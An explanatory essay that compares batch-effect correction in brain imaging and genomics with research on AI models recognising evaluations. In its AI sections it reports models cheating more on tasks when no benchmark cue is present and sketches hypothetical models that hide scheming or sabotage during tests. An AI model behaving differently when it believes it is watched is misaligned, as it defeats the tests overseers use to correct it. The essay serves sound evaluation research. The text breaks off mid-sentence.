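# What batch-effect correction in multi-site imaging teaches about AI models that behave differently under evaluation

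## Batch effects, and AI models that can tell a test from real use

A batch effect is a systematic difference between measurements caused by where, when or how people took them, not by what they measured. Laboratory biologists process tissue samples in batches, and two batches of identical tissue can give different gene-expression readings because the reagents or the technician changed. In brain imaging, the batch is usually a site, meaning a hospital, scanner or laboratory that contributes data. Few hospitals can scan thousands of people, so large studies pool scans from many sites. Researchers then try to remove differences between sites from the pooled data while keeping the differences they want to study, a process they call harmonization.

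Developers of AI language models face a similar problem. They test a model before release to predict how it will behave with real users, but the model can often tell the test from real use and may act differently. When it does, its test score partly reflects the test setting, just as a scan partly reflects the scanner that produced it. Researchers in imaging and genomics have worked on such effects for decades, and AI evaluators have already used a few of their methods. It is less clear whether the assumptions behind those methods hold in AI evaluation.

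### One brain, two scanners

The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is roughly 2.5 mm thick on average in adults. Suppose scanner A measures a person's cortex at 2.50 mm and scanner B measures it at 2.60 mm on the same afternoon. Suppose also that a disease thins the cortex by 0.10 mm. If one hospital scans all the patients on scanner B and another scans all the healthy volunteers on scanner A, the patients' true thickness of 2.40 mm is measured as 2.50 mm. The volunteers also measure 2.50 mm, so the disease appears not to affect cortical thickness.

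The error can also run the other way. Put the patients in scanner A and the volunteers in scanner B, and let the disease leave the cortex alone. The patients now average 2.50 mm and the volunteers 2.60 mm, so the study finds a thinning that does not exist. The trouble in both cases is confounding: the site and the quantity of interest vary together, and nothing in the data separates their effects. Had each hospital scanned patients and volunteers alike, a comparison within each hospital would have cancelled the offset, at least if the offset was the same for everybody. (Scanners can also differ in how widely their readings scatter, and ComBat, the standard statistical correction, adjusts for both.)

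Researchers often check for leftover site differences with a site-prediction test. They train a classifier to predict which site each scan came from, using only the scan data, and then test it on new scans. If two sites contribute equal numbers of scans, guessing is right half the time, so a classifier that does clearly better has found a site signal. The usual score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It equals the chance that the classifier rates a random scan from site A as more likely to be from A than a random scan from site B. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

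"Environment" is the general word for a site, a batch or a testing situation, and its decodability is how well a given kind of classifier can identify it. Decodability depends on the kind of classifier because a more flexible one may succeed where a simple one fails. A classifier may also identify a site from differences in its patients rather than its scanner. If one hospital treats older people, for example, a classifier can identify the hospital from their thinner cortex, and a correction that removed this difference would also remove real biological information.

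### Models as classifiers of their own situation

In AI, the two environments are the evaluation context, where a developer tests the model, and the deployment context, where people use it. Each includes the prompt, the tools and any other cues around the task. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, whether or not it mentions this or acts on it.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, a 2025 paper by Joe Needham and colleagues, reported the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell a test from real use. The method is in effect a site-prediction test with the language model as the classifier. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, the team gave nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, split evenly between tests and real use and between plain chat and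 agentic work, where a model uses tools over many steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts. Two human reviewers did better, scoring 0.996 on agentic transcripts and 0.81 on chat, compared with 0.71 to 0.77 for the best models on chat. All the models guessed "test" too often. Some responded to formatting or synthetic web pages, and the strongest named particular benchmarks.

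Newer models are better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models judge 746 transcripts. AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family scored highest in its family. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.76, but the same model had scored 0.83 the year before on different transcripts and questions. An AUC therefore depends on the transcripts as much as on the model, so comparisons across studies need care.

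Li and colleagues also found a batch effect in the measurement itself. Deployment transcripts come from many different models, and the model that wrote a transcript affected how test-like it looked. When six models each judged transcripts from all six, every judge rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The writer's identity accounted for 11.25% of the variance in scores, compared with zero in an unconfounded pool. To correct for this, they group the deployment transcripts by the writer's model family and by chat or agentic format, standardize the scores within each group, and rescale them to match the scores that the judge gives to its own family's transcripts. They compare this method to ComBat. Because some groups are small, they count the adjusted score as only a tenth of the final one. For the six models they checked, the correction moved the result closer to what each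 judge scored on its own family's transcripts alone.

In these experiments, researchers ask a model outright whether a finished transcript came from a test. The answers give a rough upper limit on what the model would notice unprompted, but only if it answers honestly, which Li and colleagues did not test. To avoid asking, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained what they call a natural language autoencoder, built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns an activation, a long list of numbers inside the network, into a short text. The second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the text has to carry information about what the activation encodes.

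Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of evaluation awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and in 16% of runs of a coding test for destructive actions. The figure was under 1% for real claude.ai conversations with users who had agreed to let their data be used for training. In the destructive-actions test, the model never said it suspected it was being tested.

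The percentages depend on a counting rule. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and counted the transcript as aware if the explanation for any one of them mentioned a test. They call the choice arbitrary, and sampling more tokens could only have raised the percentages. The explanations also contain made-up details.

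The method's readings moved in the expected direction when the researchers made prompts more realistic or pushed the model's activations towards or away from the idea of a test, which supports the method. The readings exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model voiced no awareness of being tested. For the coding benchmark, the nearest comparison in real use is probably Anthropic's internal coding sessions, not general chat. The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from those sessions, both conversations about designing evaluations, so the contrast with the benchmark's 26% holds, though the sample is small. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise comparing the figures with one another, such as 26% on one test with 16% on another, and not reading either as the model's own estimate of the odds that it is in a test.

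Developers now treat evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, as a limit on their own safety evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, expressed far more evaluation awareness than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the news publication Transformer. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra, concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment either way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, tells readers to weigh the absence of observed failures against the findings on evaluation awareness.

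### Decodable, and behaving differently

None of these figures shows that a model acts differently in a test, because the environment can be decodable without changing behaviour. A scanner can leave a pattern in the background of an image that identifies it every time and still measure cortical thickness correctly. Likewise, a model may carry a clear internal signal that it is in a test and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise.

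Recent work on open models distinguishes detecting an evaluation from acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between evaluation and deployment, at some layers, in every model it examined, and treats what a model expresses or does about that distinction as a separate measurement. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, separates whether models detect the context from whether detection changes their safety behaviour. It warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which of these was measured.

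A small experiment shows that a model can be told it is being tested and barely change its behavior. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut planted in it, with and without an opening line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but its predecessor Fable 5.1's rate only fell from 57% to 53%. Both models had the information in plain English, so decodability can hardly explain the difference. peralice describes the results, which came from a couple of days' work, as very tentative, and the version without the line may have looked like a test too. The 27-point drop therefore measures the effect of one sentence, and the difference between tests and real use could be larger or smaller.

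The newest system cards fall between the two questions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, where 43% of transcripts from an automated audit scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, against 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A score of 6 means that the judge linked an internal sign of awareness to a concrete choice by the model, which goes beyond showing that awareness can be decoded. But the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the shift in those choices, and readers need both to correct the audit's other results.

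### The evaluation-deployment gap

The missing quantity is the difference in how often a model shows a behaviour on the same tasks in the two contexts, or the evaluation-deployment gap. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define it formally under the name in their title. An auditor picks a behaviour and a scoring rule, presents each task in a range of test-like contexts and in a range of contexts resembling ordinary use, and averages the scores in each:

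gap = P(test) − P(deployment)

Each gap is specific to one behaviour, so a model can have a large gap for deception and none for arithmetic. The scoring rule must give identical answers the same score in both contexts. A grader that scored test transcripts more leniently would produce a gap without any change in the model, which would be a batch effect in the ordinary sense.

The definition does not mention awareness. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute in which measured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user's message was phrased as a question. A difference like that can distort a result even if the model does not suspect it is being tested.

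Their worked example, with invented numbers, concerns scheming, where a model covertly pursues aims that its developers or users do not share. A developer finds scheming in 5% of test runs and claims that the deployment rate is at most 10%. Suppose other evidence puts the gap at minus 20 percentage points, because the model holds back when it detects a test. Then

P(deployment) = P(test) − gap = 5% − (−20%) = 25%,

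and the claim fails although the test seemed to support it with room to spare.

The same numbers show how the gap relates to site prediction. An observer who saw only whether the model schemed, and guessed "deployment" when it did and "test" when it did not, would be right in 25% of deployment runs and 95% of test runs, or 60% overall with equal numbers of each. Any gap in behaviour therefore makes the context somewhat predictable from behaviour. But a classifier could identify the context from activations every time even if the gap were zero.

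Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that, in general, a developer can't find the gap by mixing test-like and realistic contexts and reporting the average. Their proof compares two hypothetical models in a mix where half the contexts are test-like and half resemble deployment. The first model shows the behaviour every time in the test-like half and never in the other, so its average is ½ and its gap is 1. The second shows it half the time in both halves, so its average is also ½ but its gap is 0. Since both models have the same average, nobody can work out the gap from it, however many runs it includes. Similarly, nobody can work out the offset between two scanners from the average of their pooled thickness readings.

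An average can still limit how far the test and deployment rates differ. If half the pooled contexts are tests and half are deployment, a pooled scheming rate of 5% means the deployment rate is at most 10%, because the test rate cannot be below zero. This helps only if half the pool resembles deployment, and an ordinary benchmark contains only test contexts.

How much a gap matters depends on the claim. If a model did something once in a test, the claim that it *can* do it remains true. A claim about how often it does so in deployment weakens, and a claim that the rate stays below some threshold can turn out false, as in the example. Some tasks, such as competition problems, have no natural deployment version, and Vishwarupe and colleagues class the claim as undetermined in those cases.

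The parts of the two problems match up as follows.

| Multi-site imaging | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Sample: one person's scan | Transcript: one run of the model on a task |
| Site | Evaluation or deployment context |
| Biology, such as true cortical thickness | Behavioural tendency, such as readiness to scheme |
| Offset between scanners | Evaluation-deployment gap |
| Site-prediction test | Test of evaluation awareness |

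Unlike a scanner's offset, which stays the same whatever researchers later do to the data, a language model may change in response to the correction. For example, training models against scheming also made them more aware of their situation.

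## ComBat and cortical thickness from eleven scanners

ComBat, short for "combatting batch effects", treats a scanner's influence on a measurement as a shift plus a change in spread, estimates both from the pooled data, and reverses them. *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* (Jodoin, Edde and colleagues, 2025) reports that ComBat had more than 8,000 citations in PubMed by March 2025.

### From gene chips to brain scans

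ComBat comes from genetics. A microarray is a chip that measures the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample, and laboratories often process samples in small batches. Earlier corrections tended to need batches of more than 25 samples, which most microarray studies did not have. Johnson, Li and Rabinovic (2007), in *Adjusting batch effects in microarray expression data using Empirical Bayes methods*, designed ComBat to work with fewer. "Empirical Bayes" means the method uses the data on all genes to form an expectation about how a batch affects any one of them. *Removing Batch Effects in Analysis of Expression Microarray Data* (Chen, Grennan and colleagues, 2011) compared six correction programs, and ComBat beat the other five on most measures.

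Researchers apply ComBat to brain scans by treating each scanner as a batch and each brain region, or each point in the image, as a gene. Jean-Philippe Fortin and colleagues were the first to do this, in 2017, with diffusion imaging, which tracks how water moves along nerve fibres. According to *Image harmonization* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), that work combined two datasets, each from a single scanner. Fortin and colleagues (2018) then applied ComBat to cortical thickness in *Harmonization of cortical thickness measurements across scanners and sites*, using two large multi-site studies with 11 scanners between them.

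Fortin and colleagues proposed a set of tools for plotting and identifying scanner effects, and compared ComBat with simpler corrections. *Site effects how-to and when* (Bayer, Thompson and colleagues, 2022) describes two of these corrections. The cruder one subtracts the differences between sites without considering who was scanned at each, so it can also remove real biological differences. The better one estimates the effects of site and covariates (known characteristics of each person, such as age, that may affect the measurement) together, then subtracts only the site effect. But it doesn't correct differences in spread between scanners, and its estimates become unstable when site and age vary together.

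Fortin and colleagues reported that ComBat removed unwanted variation between scanners and made later analyses more powerful and more reproducible. According to Bayer and colleagues, a classifier could no longer predict the site from the corrected data, but age could be predicted as accurately as before. The age result matters because a correction that destroyed the data would also prevent a classifier from predicting the site.

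### The model

ComBat describes each measurement, or feature, with one equation. For the thickness of one cortical region in one person's scan, it is

y = α + Xβ + γ + δε

- y is the thickness that the scanner reports.
- α is the overall level for that region across all sites.
- X holds the person's covariates, such as age and sex, and β holds the effect of each one on thickness.
- γ is the site's shift, the amount by which its scanner reads high or low.
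- ε is the person's own departure from what the covariates predict. The model draws it from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ².
- δ is the site's scale. Above 1, the scanner spreads people's readings further apart than they should be, and below 1 it squeezes them together.

All sites share α, β and σ for a given region, while each site has its own γ and δ. ComBat tries to recover α + Xβ + ε, the reading that a scanner with no shift and a scale of 1 would have given.

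The calculation takes six steps:

1. Fit the covariates. A regression on the pooled scans estimates α and β for each region.
2. Standardize. Subtract the predicted thickness from each reading and divide by σ, the typical spread, so that z = (y − α − Xβ)/σ. Every region is now on the same scale.
3. Estimate each site's raw shift and scale in each region, from the mean and variance of its z values.
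4. Shrink those estimates towards the site's average over all regions.
5. Adjust. Subtract the shrunken shift from each z and divide by the shrunken scale.
6. Restore the covariate part. Multiply by σ and add α + Xβ back, which returns the value to millimetres and keeps the effects of age and sex.

### Shrinkage, with numbers

The fourth step distinguishes ComBat from a simple shift-and-scale correction. Suppose a site contributes 10 scans, and in one region its raw shift is 0.8 standard deviations. Averaged over all regions, the same site's shift is 0.5, and the shifts vary around that average with a variance of 0.04 (the prior variance). Let the noise variance, meaning the variance of individual z values at the site, be 1. The shrunken shift is a weighted average of the raw shift and the site's average shift:

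γ* = (n × prior variance × raw shift + noise variance × average shift) / (n × prior variance + noise variance)

γ* = (10 × 0.04 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.5) / (10 × 0.04 + 1) = 0.82 / 1.4 ≈ 0.59

The region's own data get a weight of 0.4/1.4, or 29%, and the site's average gets the rest. With 100 scans the estimate would be 0.74, and with 1,000 it would be 0.79, almost the raw value.

For example, a 70-year-old scanned at this site might have a predicted thickness of 2.40 mm in a region where σ is 0.12 mm. If the measured thickness is 2.52 mm, z is 1.0. Subtracting the shrunken site effect of 0.59 leaves 0.41, and with a scale of 1 the corrected thickness is 2.40 + 0.12 × 0.41, or about 2.45 mm. Without shrinkage, the correction would have subtracted the full 0.8 and given 2.42 mm.

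The smaller correction is usually better for a small site. A mean of 10 scans has a standard error of about 0.32 here, so a raw shift of 0.8 is less than one standard error from the site's average of 0.5. Most of the difference could be due to who happened to be scanned. The true shifts have a standard deviation of only 0.2 across regions, less than that standard error, so data from the other regions help a good deal in estimating this region's shift. If the model's assumptions hold, shrinkage cuts the expected squared error of the estimated shift from 0.10 to about 0.03.

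One of these assumptions is that a site's shifts across regions come from a common distribution. A scanner that distorts one region far more than the others violates this assumption, and at a small site ComBat will then undercorrect that region. ComBat estimates the scale in a similar way, and because the shift and scale estimates depend on each other, it alternates between them until both stop changing. Jodoin and colleagues point out that the scale estimate still depends on the other regions at larger sites than it should, so a poor starting expectation can distort it even at sites with more than about 100 people.

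They also measured how many people a site needs for the correction to work. They took diffusion scans of 441 healthy adults from a study of ageing in Cambridge, distorted most of them by known amounts, and tried to match the distorted scans to the rest. They still had the originals, so they could check each corrected value against the true one. With fewer than 8 people, the correction fitted those people but worked badly on others from the same site. Performance became reasonable with between 16 and 32 people and came close to the best achievable with 64.

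### What the equation leaves out

Every site shares the same β, so the model cannot represent a scanner that changes the effect of age. A scanner could plausibly do this by reading everything 10% high. A real thinning of 0.10 mm would then appear as 0.11 mm, and subtracting a constant would not correct it. In experiments by Jodoin and colleagues, correction was adequate when the distorted site's age slope was 0.8 times the original, but the two groups no longer aligned when the slope was 1.8 times the original or zero. The failure also occurred with real data, when they matched volunteers from the US National Institute of Mental Health to the Cambridge group.

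Another limit is that ComBat protects only the differences the analyst has listed in X. Jodoin and colleagues tried it on 152 people from one site of an Alzheimer's study (100 healthy, 28 with mild cognitive impairment and 24 with Alzheimer's disease). When they estimated the site's shift and scale from the healthy people alone, the patients remained outliers after correction. When they used everyone, the correction moved the patients into the normal range. The groups also need to be reasonably balanced across sites, unlike in a study of the drug glatiramer where batch and treatment overlapped.

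Researchers have written many variants to relax these assumptions. ComBat-GAM replaces the straight line for age with a smooth curve, which suits studies that run from childhood to old age. CovBat also corrects how features vary together. Two scanners can produce the same mean and spread for every region and still differ in how strongly the regions correlate, and a classifier could use that difference to identify the site. Longitudinal ComBat gives each repeatedly scanned person their own baseline, so the correction doesn't treat their scans as unrelated. Desai, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonization of Longitudinal Multi‐Scanner Neuroimaging Data With Nonlinear Biological Associations*, combined the curves with the personal baselines. In their simulations, when the true effect of age was curved, longitudinal ComBat created batch effects in data that had none. *ComBat‐Predict Enhances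 Generalizability of Neuroimaging Models to New Sites* (2026) tests a version for sites absent from the original fit.

Ordinary ComBat moves every site towards a common average, so adding a new site changes the corrected values at all the old ones. *Alternative empirical Bayes models for adjusting for batch effects in genomic studies* (Zhang, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes another variant, in which the analyst chooses one batch as a reference. The program leaves that batch unchanged and adjusts the others to match it.

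### How much site effect remains

The most direct test uses travelling subjects, people scanned at several sites, because any consistent difference between scans of the same person comes from the sites. *Mitigating inter-scanner heterogeneity in brain MRI data* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 995 brain measures from two people scanned on 28 scanners. It scored each measure by its intraclass correlation, the share of all variation that comes from differences between people. All 995 measures varied between scanners. Cortical volume and surface area varied least, and functional connectivity, which records how activity in different regions rises and falls together, varied most. ComBat corrected most measures well but was less effective for connectivity.

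The intraclass correlation depends on both how much scanners disagree and how much people normally differ. Scanning two people is enough to show that scanners disagree, but it gives little information about how much people differ. Xiao and colleagues therefore also looked for links between brain measures and personal characteristics in 7,035 people from a Chinese imaging study. Pooling the uncorrected data produced too many statistically significant but unreliable links, a problem that ComBat largely fixed.

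A study with more travelling subjects and fewer scanners also found a clear benefit. In *Brain structure characteristics in children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder elucidated using traveling-subject harmonization* (2025), 14 people visited four scanners. Before ComBat, 40 of 82 brain regions differed significantly between scanners, and afterwards none did. But the average intraclass correlation rose only from 0.597 to 0.683, so nearly a third of the variation still came from something other than differences between people. With only 14 people, the study could also have missed small scanner effects that remained after correction.

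Some of the remaining variation would appear even with a single scanner, which gives slightly different readings of the same person on different occasions. *A resource for development and comparison of multimodal brain 3 T MRI harmonisation approaches* uses this variation as a benchmark. In its data from 10 people, ComBat and CovBat reduced the differences between scanners towards the level found within a single scanner. Correction changed the volumes of deep brain structures least, which had also varied least to begin with.

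The need for correction varies from study to study. *Validation of cross-sectional and longitudinal ComBat harmonization methods for magnetic resonance imaging data on a travelling subject cohort* (2022) found no significant scanner effect in its uncorrected structural scans and concluded that they did not need correction. Most studies have no travelling subjects, so researchers cannot check whether their scans need correction and may correct them just in case.

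*ComBatLS* (2025) covers the largest sample, 55,237 healthy people scanned at 202 sites for 51 studies. It measures the remaining effect with Cohen's f², here the variation explained by which study a person belonged to divided by the variation left unexplained. The median over brain features fell from 0.082 before correction to about 0.013 after it, so roughly a sixth remained. ComBat-GAM and the newer ComBatLS, which also preserves the effects of covariates on spread, did equally well by this measure. But a correction can remove most of the site effect on average without settling where a particular person stands in the population. For 42.2% of people, the two methods differed on whether at least one brain feature was in the top or bottom 5%.

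### Applying the same correction to evaluation scores

Correcting with a shift and a scale can be useful in AI evaluation. Li and colleagues made this kind of adjustment for the model that wrote each transcript. Their conditions were favourable because they had transcripts from every group of writers they wanted to compare, and each transcript had a graded score.

Correcting safety test scores is harder. A developer could treat each behaviour as a feature, and evaluation and deployment as two sites, then adjust the test scores to predict behaviour in deployment. The argument from here on is an inference from ComBat's equations, not a published result.

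Ordinary ComBat would move evaluation and deployment scores towards a shared average, erasing the gap the developer wants to measure. The developer would instead have to use deployment as the reference batch and adjust only the test scores. Estimating that adjustment requires deployment data, and there are none before release. After release, a developer who can score deployment transcripts by the same rule can count how often the behaviour occurs, and has much less need to correct the test.

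The developer might instead use the shift measured in an earlier model, but peralice's experiment suggests that this estimate could be badly wrong. The experiment tested models with and without a line announcing a benchmark. Removing the line raised Fable 5.1's cheating rate by 4 percentage points. Adding those 4 points to Fable 5.2's rate of 7% with the line would predict 11% without it, but the actual rate was 34%.

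Borrowing across behaviours, as ComBat borrows across brain regions, has a similar weakness. One scanner affects many regions through the same hardware, so it is reasonable to expect related shifts. There is less reason to expect this of behaviours, since each can have its own gap. Suppose the average shift over many harmless behaviours is zero, and 10 deployment runs suggest a shift of 0.8 for deception. With the same variances as before, the formula gives

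(10 × 0.04 × 0.8 + 1 × 0) / 1.4 ≈ 0.23

Shrinkage removes more than 70% of the estimated shift. It has the largest effect when data are scarce, as they usually are for rare misbehaviour in deployment. A developer could borrow information only from closely related behaviours, but would need some evidence that their gaps are similar.

#### Zero cases in 1,000 tests

Many of the most worrying behaviours never appear in a test. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and finds no sabotage. The measured rate is zero, and rescaling it still gives zero. If the runs are independent, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate under test conditions is below about 0.3%, but this bound doesn't apply to deployment if the model behaves differently there.

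If a test finds no sabotage but deployment data show it in 2% of runs, an additive correction can raise the test result from zero to 2%. That 2% comes entirely from the deployment data. The correction also gives every test run a sabotage score of 0.02, although each run either contained sabotage or did not.

Genomics has a related problem with rarely active genes, whose readings are small whole numbers and often zero. Zhang, Parmigiani and Johnson (2020), in *ComBat-seq*, simulated a gene with low counts in two batches, where one sample in the second batch had a count above 30. That sample raised its batch's mean, so a conventional correction lowered the whole batch and pushed the ordinary samples below zero. This created a false difference between healthy samples from the two batches. Their replacement, ComBat-seq, uses a distribution meant for counts, always produces whole numbers, and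 maps every zero to zero. This is sensible for gene counts, but it means even the version of ComBat built for counts would return the developer's 1,000 clean tests unchanged.

Statisticians often model rates using log-odds, but a rate of zero has log-odds of minus infinity, and no finite shift changes that. A common remedy is to add a small constant to the counts. With half a case added to both the sabotage and the clean runs, a shift of 2 in log-odds gives a predicted deployment rate of about 0.37%. With a twentieth of a case, the same shift gives about 0.04%, a tenfold difference due entirely to the analyst's choice of constant.

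#### A behaviour that appears only in deployment

A model might sabotage its work only when a task offers some temptation and the model takes the situation to be real. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of the temptation depends on the context. ComBat's equation has one term for covariates and another for the site, but none that combines them.

Suppose half of the tasks in each context are tempting. The model sabotages nothing in tests, but in deployment it sabotages 20% of the tempting tasks and none of the others. The average sabotage rate is 0% in tests and 10% in deployment, so a simple shift adds 10 percentage points to every test result.

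| | Test rate | Test rate after the shift | True deployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Tempting tasks | 0% | 10% | 20% |

The corrected average is right, but the figures in both rows are wrong. On the tasks where the risk exists, the correction understates it by half. The average would also be wrong if the share of tempting tasks changed.

This is the same flaw that Jodoin and colleagues found when two sites had different age slopes. Such differences between scanners are often mild, and ComBat tolerates mild ones. But if a model misbehaves only when it believes the stakes are real, the whole effect is an interaction between the setting and the task. An analyst could add a term for this interaction, but would have to know what tempts the model to specify it, and would need deployment runs with tempting tasks to estimate its size.

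## The glatiramer drug study, where batch and treatment overlapped

In the glatiramer study, treatments were spread unevenly across batches, and the results depended heavily on how the analysts handled batch effects. Glatiramer acetate is a multiple sclerosis drug that Teva Pharmaceuticals sells as Copaxone. Natco Pharma makes a generic version called Glatimer. Researchers treated cells with one or the other and measured gene activity to see whether the two drugs had the same effects.

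The study included 34 Copaxone samples, 11 Glatimer samples, and samples from 14 other treatments, on 17 microarray chips. Each chip held six samples, and readings differed from chip to chip, so the chip was the batch. Several chips held Copaxone or Glatimer samples but not both.

The researchers corrected the data with ComBat and listed treatment as a covariate to preserve differences between the drugs. They then tested the corrected data without including the chip in the test, and found hundreds of differences. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015) repeated these steps in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* and found 2,011 genes that differed between the drugs at a false discovery rate of 5%, meaning that about 5% of the genes on the list should be false alarms. When they left the data uncorrected and included the chip in the test instead, they found only 11.

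Two-step correction adjusts the data for batch effects and then tests for a treatment effect. One-step correction estimates both effects in a single model, so the treatment result accounts for uncertainty about the batch effect.

Nygaard and colleagues also tested whether two-step correction could create group differences in data that had none. They took a worked example from the user guide of the software package that contains ComBat and replaced the measurements with random numbers, but kept each sample's group and batch. With no real group differences, only 5% of p-values should have fallen below 0.05. More did, because the procedure had inflated the test statistic by a roughly constant factor.

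### Why the correction creates differences

A study with 12 samples in two batches might have one sample from group A and five from group B in batch 1, and five from A and one from B in batch 2. Even if the batches do not differ, the estimated shift between them will not be exactly zero, because it comes from a few noisy readings. If the estimate for batch 2 is 0.30 too high, the correction lowers all six of its samples by 0.30 too much. Group A has five of its six samples in that batch, so its mean falls by 0.25, while group B's mean falls by only 0.05. The error therefore creates a difference of 0.20 between the groups. If each batch had held three samples from each group, both means would have fallen by 0.15, and the difference between them would not have changed.

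A later test on the corrected data treats the 12 samples as independent, although the correction moved five of group A's six samples together. To see how much this matters, let σ² be the variance of a single reading, and let a batch hold a samples from group A and b from group B. The difference between the two groups within that batch has variance

σ² × (1/a + 1/b) = σ²/ν_batch, where ν_batch = 1/(1/a + 1/b).

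The best overall estimate weights each batch's difference by its ν_batch. The variance of this estimate is σ²/ν, where ν, the effective sample size, is the sum of ν_batch over all batches.

Two-step correction produces the same estimate of the difference, but the later test calculates its variance from the group totals. If the study has A samples in one group and B in the other, the test uses σ²/ν₀, where

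ν₀ = 1/(1/A + 1/B).

This is the nominal sample size. It is never smaller than the effective size, and the two are equal only if every batch has the same ratio of A to B.

In the example, each batch contributes 1/(1/1 + 1/5) = 0.83, so the effective size is 1.67. The nominal size is 1/(1/6 + 1/6) = 3. The test therefore understates the variance of the difference by a factor of 3/1.67 = 1.8. The F statistic, which compares variation between groups with variation within them, comes out 1.8 times too large. (With only 12 samples, a miscount of the degrees of freedom raises the factor to about 2, but this second error fades as studies grow.)

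| Samples of A and B in each batch | Effective size | Nominal size | Inflation of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3; 3 and 3 | 3 | 3 | none |
| 1 and 5; 5 and 1 | 1.67 | 3 | 1.8 times |
| 10 and 50; 50 and 10 | 16.7 | 30 | 1.8 times |
| 100 and 500; 500 and 100 | 167 | 300 | 1.8 times |
| 0 and 6; 6 and 0 | 0 | 3 | no valid estimate |

Collecting more samples does not help, because it multiplies both sizes by the same amount. Nygaard and colleagues confirmed this with random data for 12, 120 and 1,200 samples, all with the same 1:5 and 5:1 split and with a batch effect added to a tenth of the 20,000 genes. If there are no batch effects, ComBat's shrinkage does reduce the problem in larger studies, because it pulls the estimated shifts towards zero.

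In a large study, inflating F by 1.8 raises the false positive rate at the usual 5% threshold to about 14%. At stricter thresholds, the rate rises by a larger factor. At a threshold of 0.1%, a screen of 20,000 genes with no real differences would give about 280 false positives instead of the expected 20. Gene studies use such strict thresholds because they run so many tests.

A batch with only one of the groups allows no comparison, so it adds nothing to the effective size, although its samples still count towards the nominal size. In the glatiramer study, this was true of chips with a single drug. The other 14 treatments may have helped a little, because two drugs that never share a chip can be compared indirectly if each shares a chip with the same third treatment.

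If no batch contains both groups and there is no third group to link them, the effective size is zero. Oytam, Sobhanmanesh and colleagues (2016), in *Risk-conscious correction of batch effects*, write out what such a study measures:

(T₁ − T₂) + (B₁ − B₂),

the difference between the treatments plus the difference between the batches, as in the example of the two scanners. Oytam and colleagues developed a correction method called Harman that lets the analyst cap the risk of removing real biological signal, but no such cap can divide this total into its two parts.

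### Replies and repairs

Towfic, Kusko and Zeskind, who worked on the original drug study, accepted in *Letter to the Editor response* (2016) that two-step correction can overstate significance, but they disputed the figure of 11 genes. Each array on a chip has two strips that measure the same sample. Nygaard and colleagues had averaged the two readings, while Towfic and colleagues kept them separate and used models that allow for their similarity. With the chip still included in the test, they found 1,474 differences using one such model and 1,968 using another.

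These larger counts should be read with caution. A second reading of the same sample reduces measurement noise but does not add another sample, and averaging two equally good readings should lose little information about differences between samples. So it is hard to see how keeping the readings separate could add so many real findings. Towfic and colleagues also disclosed a commercial interest, since they worked for a company majority-owned by Teva, which funded the research.

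The difference between 2,011 and 11 is not a count of false positives either. Nygaard and colleagues also reanalysed a dataset from the original ComBat paper, with three fairly balanced batches. They found 1,003 differences with two-step correction and 377 with one-step correction. The effective sample size was 6.8, close to the nominal 7.2, so the imbalance was probably too small to explain the whole drop. The two methods differ in other ways, such as ComBat's additional correction for differences in spread.

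Li, Zhang and colleagues, including Evan Johnson, one of ComBat's designers, defend correcting batch effects before the main analysis in *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation* (2021). They argue that many analyses, such as clustering, can't easily include a batch term, and that a study with several stages should handle batch the same way in each. Correcting first also allows a richer model of the batch effect, including differences in spread.

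They attribute the false confidence to correlations that the correction introduces. The estimated shift for a batch depends on all its samples, so subtracting it makes their corrected values correlated. The pattern of these correlations can be calculated from how samples are assigned to groups and batches. The proposed fix, ComBat+Cor, corrects the data as usual, calculates the correlations, and uses them in a test that allows for correlated samples. It also adds a small amount of artificial noise, because the test requires inverting the correlation matrix and the exact matrix cannot be inverted.

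Li, Zhang and colleagues tried the repair on simulated data with the layout of a bladder cancer study. Its five batches had 11, 14, 0, 0 and 15 cancer samples and 0, 4, 4, 5 and 4 controls, which gives an effective size of 6.3 and a nominal size of 11.9. They simulated 20,000 genes, of which 2,000 truly differed between cancer samples and controls. The results with small batch effects were as follows.

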